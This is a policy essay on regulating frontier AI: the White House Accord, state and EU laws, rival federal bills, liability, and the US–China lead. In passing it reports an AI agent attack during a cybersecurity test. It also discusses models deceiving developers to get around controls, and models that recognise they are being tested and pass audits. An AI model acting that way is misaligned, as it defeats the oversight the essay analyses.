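FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson opposes the idea. Within days of the essay, he said that companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers to entry "that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He has also called making both requests "moat-digging". In August he had described competition between developers as "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A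 joint slowdown would therefore restrict a market that he thinks is working well.

The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* traces this suspicion to the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Smaller companies share the suspicion. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that open-source models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that only established companies could easily afford to comply with heavy regulation.

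The objection is stronger for some measures than for others. An audit costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue, so compulsory audits would favour the leaders unless smaller companies were exempt. A capability ceiling restricts the leaders first and lets everyone else catch up. But once companies reach the ceiling, they cannot win customers by building a more capable model, which helps the leaders because they already have the customers. These effects do not depend on Amodei's motives.

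Other current and former officials doubt that the companies need an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing law was enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern, and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

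This disagreement is partly about different kinds of cooperation. Felstead also thinks courts would allow most joint safety research between rivals, and Lehane said OpenAI didn't need a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google. None of them has shown that rivals can legally agree to train more slowly.

### What companies promised in the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence largely avoids the antitrust problem because it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Trump signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

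1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work.
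4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The controls apply during training, which is useful because the Hugging Face attack happened in a test environment and involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the Accord lets each company set its own standard of control. Business Standard points out that the Accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations.

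The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which is among the safer kinds of cooperation under antitrust law. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but promised to take these steps whether or not the law requires them. The Accord has no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

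Zuckerberg thought the Accord should make people more confident in the technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". The newsletter AI Central criticised the 308-word text for using "should" throughout and for naming no auditors or deadlines. It argued that the frontier developers already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so turning the Accord into law would burden only their smaller competitors. But the companies may not have had all of this in place, since in December they were still setting a date for hiring an auditor.

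A promise without penalties can still have legal effects. *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care* (Schildkraut, 2026) raises the possibility that the Accord will change what courts expect of a careful AI company. If it does, a developer that skipped the audit might find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

Voluntary promises to a president can also weaken when he leaves office. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their models' security and share information about risks. A review a year later found progress on testing and cybersecurity but less on public reporting of what models could do. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's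 voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

#### What the companies had asked for

Earlier in September, the signatories had asked for considerably more than they got.

| Request | Who made it | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Amodei, with a matching promise from Altman | An external auditor, with no specified level of access |
| A government requirement that other frontier developers take in such evaluators | Amodei | A voluntary promise by six companies |
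| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Amodei | Nothing |
| A narrow antitrust waiver | Amodei | Nothing |
| A federal framework with consistent safety requirements | Altman | Meetings on standards, and possible legislation later |

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the post in which Altman made his request and refused to wait for an antitrust exemption. Amodei had written that regulating every US frontier developer would be the most effective way to pace development, because it would also cover companies that don't want to cooperate.

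The companies were asking for help from President Trump, who rejected their main premise. He had called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" that same month, and he opposes a slowdown partly because of competition with China, so he was unlikely to broker limits on the speed of AI development. The Accord did bring commitments from more companies, though. Meta, which had declined to comment on the employees' statement in July, committed to an external audit in September.

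### The task force and its deadlines

After the signing, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report* says the task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibilities. Trump created it around the start of October, so the report should be due around the end of January 2027.

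Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries". Officials said industry would remain the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Under its charter, the task force will examine how the government learns about hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new powers. It could later hand its work to a permanent agency.

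The Accord gives Clayton no powers over AI companies comparable to those he had as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, from 2017 to 2020. During that time, the commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

On 3 December, members of the task force met the signatories and set some of the dates missing from the Accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

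| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted, but they leave little time to find out how well. An auditor hired on 31 December would have a month before the board's review, and the company might not finish its minimum standards until the day of the meeting. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one developer. The first reviews will therefore mostly cover whether the teams and procedures exist.

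Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is one of the task force's three vice chairs. His agency revealed on 30 September that it was investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had contained and disclosed incidents involving their agents. It plans to compel testimony from executives and from METR. The investigation gives the government some leverage that the Accord lacks, but companies may be less frank with the task force as a mediator because Ferguson can use what they tell it for an FTC investigation.

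### The cryptography case

In the same week as the meeting, the government was dealing with a much more specific danger. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

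The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted them to do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the request.

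The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement, which OpenAI published. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. Both are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

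They supported the government's call to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. They plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the NSA had called the discoveries a "significant threat" earlier that week.

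The statement did not announce a pause. It cited cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the companies were continuing their tests. It is unclear whether the companies accepted the NSA's terms for the research teams, or how many of the restrictions they would have imposed anyway.

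This was an unusually easy case for a mediator. Only two companies had reported the problem, the NSA understood it, and the companies' own systems depended on the vulnerable cryptography. Each company could report to the government without first making a deal with its rival, which reduced the antitrust risk. Keeping the methods secret cost them little commercially. A general slowdown would involve more companies, a less clearly defined danger and much larger losses. Even in this easier case, the NSA had to rely on persuasion, and the companies publicly accepted secrecy and safeguards but not the pause.

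## What would make the commitments binding?

A company can leave a voluntary agreement at any time. Amodei welcomed the Accord but argues that one company breaking its promises could endanger the public, according to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet. In November he asked Congress to write the main commitments into law. OpenAI, advocacy groups and members of Congress have competing plans, which differ most on who could stop a model and what happens if officials fail to act in time.

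### What the law already requires

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the binding rules come from the states and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who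 report a serious danger to the authorities.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will impose nearly the same duties from 1 January 2027, but large developers must also register with a new state office and help pay for it. The state has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, also starting on 1 January, adds a requirement for independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

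The EU's AI Act applies to models that companies put on the European market. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
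| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to stop an unsafe model | None | None | The European Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

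For a hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, 200 times the largest fine in New York. New York forbids large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without registering, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

The state laws also cover a narrow range of incidents. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but it counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could dispute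 whether that exclusion applies. The dispute might not matter, because McCandlish says the 10²⁶ threshold left the incident outside regulation anyway.

The US government has stopped AI models without a dedicated law. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Representative Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" resorted to an export law to hold back the company's Mythos and Fable models. His own bill would make companies report incidents and prepare responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). The government now has considerable power, but companies cannot know in advance what would lead officials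 to use it, and officials have no duty to do so.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei calls his November proposal "an early outline" of legislation. Infocom and Common Dreams (2026) describe what the five principles would require:

1. Risk assessment. A company would have to assess the dangers before it trains an advanced model or uses it internally, as well as before it sells access. Independent auditors would check the assessments.
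2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine each covered model. The government could block a model it judged unsafe.
3. Embedded evaluators. Each company would have to take in outsiders with employee-like access, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. They would investigate and report.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days would become compulsory for any model with a large gain in capability, and a qualified agency could extend it.
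5. Pacing. If a model's capabilities passed set limits and safeguards had not improved to match, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

The speed limit is the easiest of these to enforce because it applies even if nobody has proved that a model is dangerous. Pacing is the hardest, since it needs an agreed measure of capability and standard for safeguards, and the industry has neither. Congress could pass the first four principles before anyone settles the fifth, but the law would then lack a general rule against capabilities advancing faster than safeguards.

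Amodei asked for much less in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which took the Federal Aviation Administration as its model. Qualified outsiders would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He thought more aggressive measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

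An aircraft is dangerous mainly once it flies, so a regulator can wait to act until the manufacturer wants to use it. But an AI model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and power over releases would not have prevented that attack. The November principles cover training and internal use, which is the most important difference between the two essays.

Between the essays, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have required the government to meet a much stricter test before acting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

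| | June essay | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | A model's release | A model's release or use | Training as well as deployment |
| Grounds | Unacceptable risk in one of the four areas | Imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An unsafe model, or capabilities that outrun safeguards |
| Who would decide | The government, after outside testing | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
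| State laws | States keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |

Under the October draft, the danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft left out automated research, the fourth danger in Amodei's June essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed did harm on the required scale. The word "imminent" is an even bigger obstacle to pacing, because a model that helps to build a more dangerous successor may pose no immediate danger itself, and a judge would then have no grounds to stop it.

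Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October and said it went further than anything other frontier developers had offered. He still thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in the summer. By the end of November he was much harsher. He praised Amodei's essay but pointed out that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it attempted none of what the essay describes. As a test, he proposed that someone write the strong bill and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

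Others object to giving the state this much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. In June Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring a judge's involvement, as the October draft does, is one form of protection. Congress could keep that requirement and still drop the need to prove that catastrophe is imminent, because who decides a case is a separate question from how much must be proved.

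### Rival plans

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, eight days before Amodei's essay. It proposes a federal law based on the rules that California, New York and Illinois already share, which would stop the states from regulating the same risks. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

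Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviewed the blueprint line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that the blueprint describes the override of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and auditors that the rest of it depends on. For example, there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to develop one with help from the companies it will measure. If Congress overrode state laws before building the federal system, neither might be in force for years.

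Khan also objects to the deadline rule because it would weaken testing most when CAISI was busiest. If, hypothetically, CAISI could test eight models a year on time and developers finished 12, four would reach the public without a completed federal test, and developers could raise that number by releasing more models. She suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release. OpenAI could reply that an understaffed agency would otherwise hold up useful products needlessly. A fixed extension would limit the delay, and there are only about five frontier developers, so an adequately staffed government office could probably keep up.

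Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would give the government much more control. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the regulator set minimum standards for every company's safety framework and never lower the level of protection. Private firms may eventually help with inspections, but only the government can impose binding consequences. Each framework must state the conditions under which the company will stop development. If the company and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment halts until they resolve the dispute.

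Senior officials could order an immediate halt if a danger arose that the standards had not anticipated. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also wants companies to report every quarter how much of their AI research is done by AI, with an extra filing within four business days of any major change. The reports would include the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of AI-produced work that a person checks. Public companies already report their finances on a similar schedule.

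A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would place AI testing in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers could not deploy a model without taking part in the testing, and would have to hand over code, training data and the model on request. Congress would have to approve any change to the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That protects companies from a regulator that keeps widening its reach, but Anthropic's best models have already dropped below the threshold once.

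The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal rules. Sanders argues that developers should stop, not just slow down, Common Dreams reports. Like OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence, the ban would require somebody to decide when a system has surpassed people, and at what. The pause avoids much of that difficulty. A deadlock in Congress usually lets companies carry on without new rules, but under the pause they would have to wait for lawmakers to agree.

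| Plan | Who could stop a model | If officials fail to act in time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only its developer | The developer may release it |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | The developer may go ahead |
| Amodei's principles | The government | The model may help build its successors after 60 to 90 days |
| ARI's plan | The government, with a court's approval beyond 72 hours | An emergency halt lapses |
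| Casar–Sanders bill | The ban and pause would apply to everyone | The pause continues |

When capabilities are growing fast and the regulator is new, the time it has to examine models (the last column) may matter more than its formal powers. An agency that could block models but had no time to examine them would have little effect under most of these plans.

### Should federal law override state law?

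Supporters of overriding state law, known as preemption, argue that a company trains one model for the whole country and should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. OpenAI argues instead that the most serious dangers are national or international, and that addressing them requires a government with classified intelligence and weapons expertise. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would bar several kinds of state AI law for three years while companies published more about their models and lawmakers learned what to regulate.

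Congress has repeatedly refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill, and a later attempt through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise under which states could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years could not pass new laws on how companies build it. In return, large developers would face audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with at most $1 million in California. Labour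 unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours.

The burden of conflicting state rules on frontier safety is still small. The three state laws are very similar, and a company that reports incidents within New York's 72-hour limit will also meet California's 15-day limit. California and New York also let their agencies accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. ARI would extend this to other duties, so a company that met an equal or stronger federal rule would not also have to meet the state one. This would remove most of the duplication and leave states free to do more.

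Preemption would most affect laws that don't exist yet. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would keep states from regulating how companies build AI, so they couldn't require a waiting period or a capability ceiling. Three years is a long time to block such laws when Amodei forecasts a devastating AI botnet by September 2027 at the latest. He now says federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier safety, but thinks national rules make more sense for ordinary matters like content labels and deepfakes.

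A capability ceiling set by a state such as California could impose that state's judgement on the whole country, since few developers would stop doing business there. It is reasonable to object that this is undemocratic. A federal law that set its own ceiling would answer the objection, but one that only required reports would not.

### Should compliance protect a company from lawsuits?

A company that follows every safety rule may still cause harm, and the victims may sue. A liability shield, or safe harbour, would let the company defend itself by showing that it had complied. Supporters argue that expert regulators judge technical risks better than a jury that sees only the accident, and that companies would accept stricter testing if passing gave them some legal protection.

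American law treats federal approval as a shield against lawsuits for some medical products but not others. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later it let a patient sue a drug company even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's warning label. The case for a shield is strongest when the regulator has examined the product thoroughly before approving it, and under current state laws nobody approves AI models.

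Amodei would give companies no legal protection for complying. He wants them to be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, with each party paying according to its fault. ARI also rules out immunity for developers. It would allow private inspectors some protection at first, to help a market develop, but only while government examiners were checking the same risks. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors". Khan points out that this leaves practical questions open, including whether compliance would be a complete defence or only evidence that the company had been careful.

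Treating compliance as evidence seems the better choice for now. It gives careful companies some benefit, but a court could still hold a developer responsible if the developer knew about a danger that the rules had missed. The rules will often miss dangers because each generation of models has new abilities.

Some people would rely mainly on lawsuits. Hyperdimensional's proposal argues that courts can already hold AI companies liable under common law without a new act of Congress, though the rules may need to change a good deal in the long run. But a company could not pay for a very large disaster. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on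 a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would prevent $2 billion in expected damage. A court also cannot compensate people for a permanent loss of human control. Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability.

### Can companies game the reports?

The state laws make a company's promises enforceable but let each company choose what to promise. Suppose one developer promises that its monitors will catch 99% of serious misbehaviour, and they catch 97%. Another promises "appropriate monitoring" and catches 60%. California could fine the first developer for breaking its framework, while the second might have complied with its own. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its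 commitment to pause.

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a reporting requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they wanted to, and he thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too. He cites Anthropic's decision to write a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law while keeping its own Responsible Scaling Policy "for real". A company may want to set itself goals that it isn't sure of meeting, so having two documents need not mean bad faith. But if the law doesn't cover the more ambitious document, it can enforce only the commitments that are easier to meet.

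Mandatory tests have a similar weakness. The major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them, so requiring this may change little, as Mowshowitz fears. Westover and Sheffield of the AI Futures Project go further, arguing that case-by-case regulation of models is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They add that companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

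Even so, the existing reports have been useful. They give outsiders specific claims to check, provided the outsiders can see the evidence, and Mowshowitz says they often reveal facts that embarrass the companies or alarm everyone else. METR could challenge Anthropic's reasoning about automated research because Anthropic had to set it out. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although a company has a defense if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

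Several changes would make gaming harder. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy of each report with a regulator, who could check what the public version left out. The state laws require companies only to keep the redacted information for five years. ARI separates two questions that ordinary audits tend to merge: whether the company followed its framework, and whether the framework was good enough. The government would always answer the second question itself. In the monitoring example, government examiners could set a minimum of, say, 95%, and the company with the vague promise would fail.

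Who chooses and pays the auditors also matters. Anthropic's October draft would let developers pay them directly if the fee didn't depend on the result. An auditor could still be lenient with a client to keep its business. Under ARI's plan, fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would rotate. Once the market matured, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

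These measures make it harder for a company to choose a friendly auditor or a meaningless standard, which are the forms of gaming that a law can most easily prevent. They do not fix an unreliable test. An honest auditor may still pass a dangerous model if the model recognises that it is being tested.

### After the November elections

The midterm elections made a federal law more likely, but the president can still veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against Republicans.

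If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Wiblin considers that achievable. Hawley and other Republican senators have led efforts to regulate AI, and four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks a bill that could win that much support today would probably be too weak to be much use.

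Narrower measures have a better chance of becoming law. Wiblin expects wide support for making companies protect their models from theft, and sees signs of support for whistleblower protection, incident reports to Congress and emergency shutdown powers. Congress could also put money for CAISI into a defence or spending bill that the president would find hard to veto. The money could be used to start hiring and training the federal testers that most of the larger plans depend on.

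The new majorities can investigate without the president's signature. They can call company staff to testify under oath about what their companies are training, which safety tests the companies have not published, and what happened in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. They could also demand the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Lawmakers would then have some of the information that mandatory reports are supposed to provide, without waiting for a new law.

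Wiblin thinks a two-thirds majority for slowing AI down would probably require another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. He expects that the public would then make a simple demand, a ban on superintelligence, and that many of the legislators responding to it would know little about AI. He wants California to act in the meantime, and he urges specialists to draft good legislation now because they may have only days or weeks to do so after an incident.

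## Can the limits hold if China and others stay outside them?

Congress can regulate developers in the United States, but it has little power over developers in Beijing or Hangzhou. President Trump gives this as a central reason for refusing to slow down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). After a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Jamaica Gleaner, *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel*, 2026).

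The objection is strongest if Amodei is right about the danger, which Trump denies. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies will build the same dangerous systems, and the Chinese government may have them first. American evaluators and regulators will have no say in how safe those systems are. The United States will have lost its lead, and the slowdown will have delayed the systems by a few months at most.

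Amodei accepts most of this. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he writes that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are avoiding. If those projects avoided an alignment failure, he argues, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore thinks democracies can slow down by no more than their lead.

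Bauschard distinguishes between kinds of AI lead. The United States might have the best model while China has AI running in more factories, and a country with a high benchmark score still has to build drones and train the units that fly them. He thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter. This is a good reason to doubt that a lead of a few months on benchmarks would decide a war. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a country can use a better model for those immediately, without building anything.

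### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that gap, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The total of nine months is in the middle of Amodei's range of 6 to 12. Trump estimates that the gap is at least a year and perhaps a year and a half. If he is right, a delay would put the American lead at less risk than Amodei assumes.

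Chinese models may now trail the frontier by less time than before, but by nearly as much in ability. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the frontier by four months since January 2026, and most leading Chinese companies publish their best models this way. Those four months amount to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain that would have taken more than six months at the earlier pace of roughly 15 points a year. The shorter lag may be mainly due to faster progress at the frontier.

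Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). This conflicts less with the other estimates than it seems, because a small percentage difference in scores can still take months to make up. On Epoch's index, for example, 8 points is only about 5% of a score of 150.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the size of the gap also depends on how it is measured, because companies release models in jumps. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, the next scores 156 in July, and a Chinese model released in September scores 153. Three estimates of the gap are defensible. It is eight months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and two months if measured from the July model, which it doesn't match.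 It is five months if measured from April, when a straight line between the American models reaches 153.

### How much of the lead would a slowdown use?

The simplest calculation assumes that American progress stops during a delay while Chinese progress continues at full speed. The table shows the share of the lead that each delay would then use up.

| Delay | If the lead is 6 months | If it is 9 months | If it is 12 months |
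|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 23% | 15% | 12% |
| One 90-day wait | 49% | 33% | 25% |
| Two 90-day waits | 99% | 66% | 49% |
| Three 90-day waits | 148% | 99% | 74% |

By these numbers, Anthropic's six-week delay would not erase the lead, but a series of compulsory delays could do so within about a year. Both assumptions exaggerate the effect of delays, though.

Because research continues during a wait, the resulting delay can be much shorter than the wait itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and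 the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions. Five months would still be more than half of a nine-month lead, though far less than the total length of all the waits.

Chinese progress would probably slow down too, because Chinese developers would have less to copy if American models arrived later. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. They learn which methods work, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation recovers about half of that lead. To take a made-up figure, if half of every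 American delay passed on to China, every percentage in the table would halve.

The same estimate gives a rough measure of how far limits on computing power would set American developers back. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months if they all count equally. If American developers halved the computing power they use to improve models, they would lose about three months of their lead. Cutting it to an eighth would lose them nearly ten months, which is more than Epoch's average gap.

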